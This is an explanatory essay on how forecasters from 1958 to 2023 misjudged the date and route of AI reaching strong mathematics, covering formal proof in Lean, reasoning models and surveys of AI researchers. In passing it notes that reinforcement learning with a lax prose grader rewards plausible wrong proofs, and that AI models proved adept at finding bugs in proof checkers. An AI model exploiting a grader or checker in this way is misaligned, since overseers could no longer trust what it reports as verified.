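# Why forecasters misjudged the route by which AI reached strong mathematics

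## What was predicted and how to compare it with what happened

People have been predicting when machines would do strong mathematics since at least 1958, and many also had a particular kind of machine in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Fourteen months later, a system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was also solved in November 2026.

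A forecast like that may be wrong about the date or about the route, meaning the kind of system and training by which AI reaches a capability. A forecaster can make either error without the other, for example by expecting the right kind of system but missing the date by twenty years, or by naming the right year but the wrong kind of system.

### Three levels of mathematics

"AI will do mathematics" can refer to very different tasks. The easiest are short-answer contest problems, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" A computer can grade a response by comparing it with the stored answer, 24, so a response that reaches 24 through bad reasoning gets full marks. The best-known collection of these problems is MATH, from 2021.

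The IMO gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, and grades their full written proofs, so a correct answer loses points if the reasoning has a gap. But contestants know before starting that the problem setters have a proof and that it needs no theory beyond what a well-prepared teenager can learn. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) makes this point about the 2025 results, when several models solved five of the six problems. Because Olympiad problems have known answers, success on them did not have to carry over to research.

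An open research problem has no known solution. The statement may be false, or its proof may need ideas that don't exist yet. Open problems also vary widely in importance. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the 1,179 conjectures on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős as running from minor curiosities to central questions. To assess a claim that an open problem was solved, one needs to know which problem it was and whether the solution was complete. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, it counted 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They judged at least three of the results to be of "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics.

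Mathematicians distinguish competition problems from open problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told interviewers from the research group Epoch AI that an IMO gold was "a pretty good baseline" for what to expect of current AI, and he treated open problems as a separate matter.

### Two families of method

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In ordinary mathematical prose, the proof goes like this.

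> Let m and n be even. Then m = 2j and n = 2k for some whole numbers j and k. So m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number, and hence even.

A general-purpose language model, trained on broad text and used for many tasks, can write this proof. It produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, just as it would produce a recipe or a letter, and nothing in that process blocks a false step. Any reader will spot a mistake in three lines, but someone with the right expertise has to read a hundred pages.

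The other family of methods works with formal proof, which means proof in a language whose every step a computer can check. Recent AI mathematics mostly uses Lean, which is both such a language and the program that does the checking. Here is the same theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in the tutorial that Lean's developers publish:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
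    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even": n is even if there exists a k with n = 2k. The next two lines state the theorem that if `hm` is a proof that m is even and `hn` is a proof that n is even, then m + n is even. The `match` line unpacks the two proofs. In the last line, `hm` gives a number j and the fact `hj` that m = 2j, and `hn` does the same for n with k. The proof then uses j + k as the number whose double is m + n. To justify this, `rw` replaces m with 2j and n with 2k, then multiplies out 2(j + k) using the library fact `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are then 2j + 2k, so Lean accepts the proof. If the proof had used j × k instead, the last rewriting step would have failed and Lean would have returned an error.

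A program can search for such a proof much as a chess program searches for a win. Lean treats the theorem as a goal. The program tries a move, for example opening up `hm`, and Lean returns an error or whatever goal remains. The program then continues from there, or backs up and tries something else, until no goal is left. With 30 plausible moves at each point, there are about 590 trillion ten-move sequences, too many to try them all, so designers usually add a neural network that guesses which moves look promising. A bad guess only wastes time, because the checker rejects any false step.

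To get that safety, somebody must state the problem in Lean before the search can start, and write any definitions it needs that Lean doesn't already have. Volunteers have built a large shared library, Mathlib, for this purpose. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that formalized the prime number theorem, a result about a century old, and explains that such work is worth doing because later users can reuse every lemma, so Lean gets easier as more people work in it. A language model writing prose doesn't need this preparation and can draw on whatever mathematicians have written in ordinary language, including in fields that nobody has formalized.

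Trusting a formal proof also means trusting, among other things, the program that checks it. In Lean, every proof must pass a small core program called the kernel. The Lean developer Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users should also run the proof through several independent checkers, in the hope that no two share a bug. Such bugs became a more pressing worry in 2026, when AI models turned out to be very good at finding them. The developers responded with more checkers, and with checkers that have their own proofs of correctness.

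Readers also have to trust the formal statement, because a proof checker can't confirm that it means what was intended. Suppose the first line of the example read `∃ k, n = k`. Every number would count as "even", and Lean would accept a proof of the theorem even though the theorem meant nothing. For this reason, verifying the Riemann hypothesis took more than one run of a program. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what volunteers established: that experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

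The two families differ in how a system looks for a proof, and the final file does not always show this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents, copies of a language model that work on a task with tools, which reached their solution after about 88 hours. Turning it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, so the formal proof served as a check on an argument the agents already had. For the Riemann hypothesis, Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic worked with its model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper in English. Claude is a general-purpose language model, but someone who looked only at the published file would take the result for a success of formal search. A forecaster who predicted in 2000 that "computers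 will prove theorems in a formal language" would have been right about the format but could still have had an entirely different machine in mind.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts at a problem, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt pushes the model's parameters in the direction (R − b) ∇ log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, R is its reward and b is the average reward. Suppose a model tries a problem 64 times and gets it right four times, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then b is 1/16, so each right attempt gets a push of weight 15/16 towards being repeated, and each wrong one gets a push of weight 1/16 the other way. This method needs a score that is reliable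 and easy to compute. A computer can compare short answers, and the proof checker Lean can verify formal proofs, but a person or another model has to grade proofs written in prose. If that grader accepts wrong proofs that look plausible, training will reward them.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers first train to predict text and then train further, by reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of steps before it answers. Without the further training, a model tends to commit to an answer within the first few words of its response to a hard question. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes this, because attempts in which the model writes out its working, finds a contradiction and starts over succeed more often, and the training makes them more common. The resulting model can also use more computation on harder questions. Leech and colleagues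 estimate very roughly that a result in OpenAI's October release took 1 to 20 million tokens on average, or $100 to $1,000. The model remains general-purpose, so the same system can write software and answer email. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* records that the tournament that produced the 2.3% figure ran from June to October 2022, so its participants were forecasting an achievement by a kind of model that was not yet on the market.

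### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast names an event, a date, a probability and an assumed method. The superforecasters' forecast gives the event (an AI winning IMO gold), the date (2025) and the probability (2.3%), but not the method. The tournament did ask participants for their reasons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months in which specialists and superforecasters explained their judgments to each other. But the widely quoted 2.3% figure doesn't include those reasons. Many forecasts of machine mathematics also omit the method, and some omit the probability as well.

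A probability alone can be badly off, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster misjudged the route. Two people might each have given a 2% chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025, one because they thought formal search was the only serious approach and needed another decade, and the other because they thought language models would keep improving but never get past plausible-sounding text. We could only tell these different mistakes apart if the forecasters had written down what they assumed.

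The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened, sometimes require a particular method. If they accept only formal proofs, a perfect proof in prose does not count. A forecaster who expects AI to succeed with prose proofs first may therefore reasonably give a low probability under those rules. Comparing a forecast with what happened requires checking whether the outcome meets the criteria.

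Superforecasters gave the IMO gold a 2.3% chance. An event with that probability happens about once in 43 tries, so a good forecaster who makes hundreds of such predictions will see several of the events occur. One occurrence doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, but it is evidence, and its strength depends on the alternative forecast. Specialists in the same tournament gave the gold 8.6%, so the outcome favours them over the superforecasters by a factor of just under four, which is notable but far from decisive. Over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

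A run of misses in the same direction would count for more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on the tournament's four questions about AI benchmarks, including the IMO, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. Progress beat expectations on all four. The four probabilities shouldn't be multiplied together as if the questions were independent, because a single wrong belief about how fast language models would improve could cause all four misses. They are better counted as one or two independent misses. They do point to a shared assumption that failed, and an assumption about method is an obvious candidate.

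The table sets out the main dated forecasts alongside what happened.

| Year | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of AI | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years | None had by 1968 |
| 2000 | Timothy Gowers, mathematician | Computers may overtake people at proving theorems by 2099 | AI proofs settled two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026 |
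| 2016 | AI researchers, in a survey | Machines that prove theorems fit for top journals are decades away | OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026 |
| 2021 | Forecasters for Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher | Best score on MATH of about 13% by June 2022 | About 50% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists | IMO gold by 2025: 2.3% and 8.6% | Gold level in July 2025 |
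| 2025 | Daniel Litt, in a bet | AI will not write papers to match the year's best by 2030 | Deadline 2030; at least three "Fields Medal level" results by October 2026, by the count of Leech and colleagues |

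## Early predictions: Simon and Newell in 1958, Gowers in 2000

The oldest forecast in the table comes from a banquet speech Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of programs. They based these predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", according to the passage reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*.

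One of those developments was the Logic Theorist, a program Simon and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. It was running by 1956.

### What the Logic Theorist did

The Logic Theorist worked on *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work of the 1910s in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter contains theorems about "or", "not" and "implies", which follow from five axioms. The program searched backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for a known result that would yield the theorem if some simpler statement were true, then tried to prove that statement in the same way.

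The theorem that p implies p can be proved by working backward. One axiom is that "p or p" implies p, so the new goal is to show that p implies "p or p". Another axiom is that q implies "p or q", and substituting p for q gives exactly that statement. Together, the two axioms prove the theorem in two steps.

Working backwards has the advantage that every step is connected to the goal. The alternative is to start from the axioms and list everything that follows from them until the theorem turns up. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would eventually type out all the books in the museum given enough time. The Logic Theorist also used heuristics, rules of thumb for dropping goals that looked too complicated or had little in common with any known result. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented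 the program as part of a psychological theory of how people solve problems, so they also took its successes as evidence about people.

The team gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, letting it use earlier ones in its proofs, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and one was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. In 1956 no one had seen a machine do anything like this, and going from nothing to 38 theorems in a single project looked like a trend.

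### Why the search explodes

Suppose a proof is twenty steps long and there are ten things to try at each step. There are then 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checks a million of them every second, far faster than any machine of the 1950s, would need about three million years to check them all. Making the computer ten times faster lets it search one step deeper in the same time.

Heuristics help by cutting the number of things to try:

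| Choices at each step | Sequences of 20 steps | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 million years |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 second |

Cutting the choices at each step from ten to two makes a hopeless search trivial, which is why Simon and Newell had such faith in heuristics. But the search still becomes impractical as proofs get longer. With two choices at each step, finding a forty-step proof takes nearly two weeks, and finding a sixty-step proof takes about 37,000 years. The heuristics also have to be very good, because a search that discards the right move even once will miss the proof.

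Simon and Newell were extrapolating from 52 theorems that gave little sign of this, because most have short proofs and the program had only a few dozen results to draw on. Searching for such proofs takes little computation. A mathematician trying to prove something important and new has thousands of known results that might apply, and the proof may run to hundreds of steps, so the search is much larger.

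Another problem with the evidence was that this part of logic can be done without any search. A statement built from "or", "not" and "implies" is a theorem exactly when it is true for every combination of true and false for its letters. For example, "p implies p" is a theorem because it is true whether p is true or false. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM computer with a systematic procedure of this general kind, without trying to imitate people, and it proved more than 200 theorems of *Principia* in a few minutes of computing time. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were therefore evidence about a subject that has a mechanical test for theorems, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no such test exists for mathematics in general.

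Some contemporaries objected straight away, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote to the journal. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" before answering them in turn. Others shared the expectation but set no deadline, which is the main reason the version in Fortune (1958) has held up well. The magazine told its readers that computers had so far added little to pure mathematics but that one might someday discover and prove a brand-new theorem.

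### The four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

By the end of 1968, no computer had produced an important theorem. People most often cite two later results as fulfilling the prediction.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that if the theorem were false, a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of a fixed list of arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer then confirmed that one could simplify the map at that spot and extend a four-colouring of the simpler map back to the original, so the five-colour map could not exist. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The future role of computers in mathematics*, the list had 1,936 entries, and the problem had been open for 124 years.

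The theorem was important, but the conjecture dated from the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken supplied the strategy and designed the list. The computer did a very long calculation that they had specified. Many mathematicians were uneasy even about that, because nobody could check the calculation by hand. At the Heidelberg event, the algebraist Efim Zelmanov cited the four-colour proof when explaining his pessimism about machine-generated proofs.

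The Robbins conjecture comes closer to the prediction. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to determine the whole subject. Two of them say that "or" doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its terms. The third, writing n for "not" and + for "or", is

> n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

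Several good mathematicians failed to settle the question. In October 1996 the program EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, found a proof that people could follow, after about eight days of computing. EQP combined equations to get new ones, simplified them, discarded any that grew too long, and repeated this until it reached a proof.

Even so, the prediction was for an important theorem by 1968. Robbins had asked the question, and Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to find two elements satisfying one further equation. The problem also suited a machine unusually well, because it has a short list of axioms, uses a single kind of step, and requires no knowledge of the rest of mathematics. Programs of this type later settled other algebra questions with the same compact form, but they didn't spread to number theory or analysis,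 where most of the famous open problems are.

Colton's survey from the 2000s, *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, tested the 1958 prediction. He pointed out that being new is not enough, since a program can define any number of new concepts about which there is nothing interesting to prove. He concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important, although programs had discovered important conjectures and had proved well-known results.

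Whether the prediction has come true depends on what "discover" means. If it means finding the proof, AI systems fulfilled the prediction in 2026, about 58 years late. If the machine must also come up with the statement it proves, the best-known results of 2026 don't qualify, because people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Simon and Newell were also wrong about the route. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, whereas they had been working on programs that looked at a few well-chosen positions, as people do. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig got the date right in their 1995 textbook by plotting the ratings of the best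 chess programs since 1965 and extending the line. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts did badly because they had no such measure to extend. Theorem proving had no scale on which to place both the 38 theorems of *Principia* and an important new theorem.

### Gowers's essay of 2000

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, made his forecast in *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000), an essay mostly about his own research interests. He asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099 and thought that computers could well be better than people at proving theorems by then.

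To make this plausible, Gowers wrote out a conversation between a mathematician and a computer. The mathematician asks whether every set containing at least some fixed fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to N must contain three numbers of the form a, a + d and a + d². The computer answers yes, because d could be 0, which makes all three numbers the same. The mathematician rules that out. The computer then suggests induction, a standard technique, but the mathematician dismisses it and asks for examples. The computer contributes standard techniques and examples rather than brilliant ideas, and the mathematician decides which are worth pursuing.

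Gowers expected computers to develop in three stages. At first they would be something like a very good reference library of standard results and methods. In the middle stage, the one in the conversation, they would help mathematicians without threatening them, because they would do the routine parts of a proof and leave the interesting parts to people. Later they would find whole proofs better than people could, and mathematicians would be left to learn how to operate theorem-proving machines and look for good uses for them.

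The essay assumed that progress would come from working out how mathematicians find proofs and programming it. *The future of proof* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2015) reports that Gowers made this argument explicitly to a panel that year. He argued that an experienced teacher can more or less say how a diligent but not very bright student would find a proof, so it should be possible to write the process down formally. With a well-organised database of existing mathematics as well, a computer might one day prove things as people do. He saw a good chance that human mathematicians would be obsolete by the end of the century. Once computers were good at proving results, he expected them to become good at choosing which results to prove.

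In 2013 Gowers and Mohan Ganesalingam released a program that solved simple textbook problems and wrote up its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. They deliberately used hardly any new techniques. When they asked readers of Gowers's blog to tell the program's write-ups from students', many got it wrong, which surprised both Gowers and Ganesalingam.

By 2017 Gowers had changed his predicted date but not the method he expected to work. In the abstract of his talk *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he predicted that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". He planned to look closely at how people keep the search small on a few problems. This was in the spirit of the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* teaches rules of thumb to students, though Gowers wanted to teach computers.

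Simon and Newell had drawn on the same book. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, write that Newell became fascinated by Pólya as a physics student and took every class he taught. The Logic Theorist was an attempt to put heuristics of that sort into a machine. The two forecasts therefore rest on the same idea about method, and both faced the obstacle of the search explosion. Simon and Newell thought they already had enough of the answer, while Gowers thought that finding it would take decades of careful work.

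### How the essay compares with 2026

Gowers held to his approach into the 2020s. In January 2023, when language models had just become famous, G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* described the long-term goal of his work as enabling computers to replicate what mathematicians do. In a comment quoted in Haggstrom's *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, he later recalled that at first it was possible to laugh off the problems that language models had supposedly solved.

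Gowers began to take language models' mathematics seriously in May 2026, after trying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. He judged one result that it found in under two hours to be worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", as quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). In August, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. That problem concerns the number of points needed to guarantee a single-coloured triangle when every pair of points is given one of k colours. The new proof shows that this number grows faster than cᵏ for any constant c.

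Then in September, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote about his own group in Cambridge, which had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by understanding how people prove them. He said that language models could now do this without any of the group's insights, which removed one of the main motives for the work, and that the group had "had to swallow the bitter lesson". "The Bitter Lesson" is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that in AI general methods with more computation keep beating systems built on human knowledge of the task. Gowers added that the group had always known this might happen but was surprised by how quickly it did.

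Parts of the essay read like a description of 2026. Mathematicians talk with a computer in ordinary mathematical language, and it suggests techniques and offers examples. The joke about d = 0 also has a counterpart, since a system can still produce a correct proof of a badly stated problem that nobody meant to ask. In the essay's last stage, Gowers pictures people looking for good uses for theorem-proving machines. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose something similar in *Mathematics of the Future*, where they want mathematicians to turn towards interpreting, organising and explaining what AI produces.

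The middle stage fits less well, because it was so short. At the time of the Olympiad gold in July 2025, language models were producing little research mathematics of any interest. By October 2026 Etingof and Gerovitch could write that the models produce a decent result, sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. By their account, many results already don't need the person who steers the conversation in Gowers's dialogue. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Ben Green opened a Royal Society meeting that autumn by saying, in a single sentence, that a golden age was possible and that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, whereas Gowers's essay places the golden age and the threat in different periods.

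Machines also didn't improve in the order that the 2015 argument implies, in which the computer starts as a plodding but reliable student and gets better from there. Language models could write fluent proofs on advanced topics well before they could be trusted with easy ones. In August 2026, after a famous problem in group theory had been solved, Gowers still thought that language models were not better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that they work so much faster than people that, if they were better at everything, there would be far more results.

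The biggest difference is that nobody wrote down a theory of how mathematicians find proofs and gave it to the models. The models did train on an enormous amount of mathematics written by people, which resembles Gowers's database, but I think this only partly supports his prediction. Gowers told the 2015 panel that published proofs give little clue to how anyone discovered them. The false starts and the reasons for giving up on an approach mostly come up only in informal conversation. If that is right, a model trained only on the literature should have been good at writing proofs and poor at finding them, which is a fair description of language models up to about 2023. Reinforcement learning supplied much of what was missing by letting models learn from their own false starts, and they acquired something like the habits that Gowers wanted to describe.

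### Too early and too late

Simon and Newell's forecast failed outright, since they allowed ten years for something that took 68. Gowers's forecast of 2000, read literally, is on course to be right, because 2026 falls within its limit of 2099. His 2017 version clearly missed, because he expected computers to surpass people at finding proofs in "a small number of decades", which can hardly mean before 2037, and AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis by late 2026. One could still say that computers have not surpassed people at finding every kind of proof, but it would be odd to wait until 2037 to accept that the overtaking has happened.

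Simon and Newell's prediction was too early and Gowers's was too late, although both assumed that progress depended on how fast people would learn to program human problem-solving. Simon and Newell had just had a success and expected the rest to go quickly. Gowers had seen decades of slow progress and expected it to take much longer. He was probably right about that method, since by his own account his group had not succeeded with it by the time language models reached strong mathematics. But he underestimated the chance that another method would succeed first. An estimate of when one method will succeed is an estimate of the latest plausible date, because any other method that works can only bring the event forward.

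A forecaster can also get the date nearly right for no good reason. Lipton (2011), in *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy*, wrote just after IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Fifteen years and six days separated Deep Blue's first win in a single game against Kasparov from Watson's victory, and he took this as the interval between IBM's breakthroughs. Adding it again gave 22 February 2026, and for that day he imagined the news that an IBM "automated mathematician" called Thomas J. claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis in a well-written paper of over 100 pages. He was about nine months out, but he had the wrong company and the wrong kind of machine.

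## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

The best evidence of what AI researchers expected as a group comes from four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from spring 2016, in which researchers estimated when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a modified version run in 2019. The research group AI Impacts repeated the original survey in 2022 and again, with some added tasks, in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2022.

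| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences in 2018 | 524, of which 296 had usable forecasts | 20% |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

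Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, so a small fraction of them answered any one question. The 2016 survey got 45 forecasts about the Putnam competition and 31 about theorems. The 2019 survey got 45 and 40, and the 2023 survey got around 250 for each task. The respondents knew how to build AI systems, but nobody checked whether they knew what a top mathematics journal would accept.

### The mathematical questions

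Two mathematical tasks appeared in every survey. One was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada with twelve problems worth 120 points. The other was to prove, routinely and autonomously, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". A third task, added in 2023, was to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". None of the surveys included the IMO, so the Putnam is the closest substitute.

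The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought each task had a 50% chance of being done.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2032 | By 2033 | November 2025 |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | 2042 | 2045 | Not fully met by December 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | September 2026 |

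The date for the Putnam is when the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The solutions had been public for a year, so the score calls for some caution, but within months models were solving problems that had no published solution.

The theorem task is harder to judge. By October 2026 AI systems were clearly proving results good enough for a top journal. But the task also requires the AI to come up with the statements it proves, and the best-known results don't meet that requirement, just as they fell short of Simon and Newell's prediction. Grace and colleagues omit the requirement when they summarise the task in the main text of their 2023 results, so a reader of the summary would count the task as achieved.

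The Navier–Stokes solution counts as the long-standing problem, according to OpenAI's account of how its agents found it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count, because a mathematician worked on it with the model.

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys asked respondents when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task therefore became feasible no later than the announcement that AI had done it, and possibly up to a year earlier. Allowing for this makes the 2016 and 2023 forecasts look slightly worse than they do in the table.

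### How the researchers pooled the answers

A year like 2050 in the table is not the answer of a typical respondent, or an average of everyone's answers. Each person gave three points on a curve, for instance a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve F(t) to the three points, where F(t) is the person's probability that the task will be feasible within t years. They used gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents at each t:

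> F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The pooled median is the t at which F̄(t) reaches 50%. Here is an invented example with three respondents:

| Years from now | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 20 | 90% | 31% | 2% | 41% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 5% | 51% |
| 50 | 100% | 77% | 11% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 31% | 76% |

The three people's average probability passes 50% after about 29 years, while their individual medians of 10, 30 and 150 years average 63. The sceptic has much less influence on the pooled median than on the average of the medians, because a probability can't go below zero, however distant the sceptic's date is.

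The surveys also report an interval, from the year when the pooled curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. In the example it runs from about 12 to 95 years. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, about half of all events should fall inside such intervals. An interval can be wide because every respondent is unsure, or because the respondents are each fairly confident but disagree with each other, as the optimist and the sceptic do here. Respondents to the real surveys disagreed a lot. In 2019, 22 people estimated how many years it would take for a machine to have an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants, and their answers ran from 4 to 400. One respondent put the theorem task's chance at 90% only after 60,000 years.

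Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers differently, taking the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's scale numbers and drawing the one curve with those two values. In the example this gives exactly the moderate's curve, with a median of 30 years and an interval from 17 to 48, which does not show the disagreement. The choice of method affects the forecasts for the mathematical items and can even change their order. For the theorem task in 2019, averaging the curves gives an interval from 2031 to 2100, while Zhang and colleagues' method gives 2034 to 2059, though the medians are only two years apart. Averaging the 2016 answers puts the Putnam ten years before publishable theorems, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method puts it four years after them.

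Some of the raw answers can be read without pooling. In 2016, 27 respondents gave a probability that a machine would match the best Putnam entrants within ten years, that is, by mid-2026. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 17%. Both figures were the same for the 15 people who answered the same question about theorems. A mean of 17% was a poor forecast but not an absurd one, and most of it came from a few optimists. In 2019 the mean probability for the Putnam was 24% within five years and 49% within ten. DeepSeek's announcement came after six years, so the 2019 respondents were not far off on this question.

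### Mathematics at the end of the queue

In 2016 respondents expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. They put proving publishable theorems last and the Putnam competition second to last, just after writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. They expected AI to beat the best Go players, after no more practice games than a human professional has played, 15 years before it could write such a novel, with no other task in between. They expected a machine surgeon by 2053, several years before a machine that could write papers for top mathematics journals. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people only a year or two after they could write those papers.

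By 2023 respondents expected a machine to succeed at the Putnam within ten years, sooner than they had before, but they put the other two mathematical tasks last among the 39. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a publishable machine-learning paper in 19, prove theorems in 22 and solve a long-standing open problem in 27. The last date, 2050, is three years later than the one they gave for machines outdoing human workers at everything. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that no mathematician has solved.

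Grace and colleagues also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. More answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other heading, but that category includes programmers, so the count doesn't show how many people had mathematicians in mind.

AI researchers were not too cautious about every task. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four milestones reached by the start of 2022, and they counted two. Programs had beaten professional poker players and mastered the full set of Atari video games. Respondents had expected the first milestone to be outplaying the best humans on new levels of *Angry Birds*, within about three years, but the best human players were still ahead in 2022.

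A grantmaker writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 found that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than researchers forecast in 2016, while language, including programming, had progressed faster. Mathematics also turned out to progress faster than expected. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but electricians were still needed to wire a house. Respondents to the 2023 survey had expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it solved such a problem.

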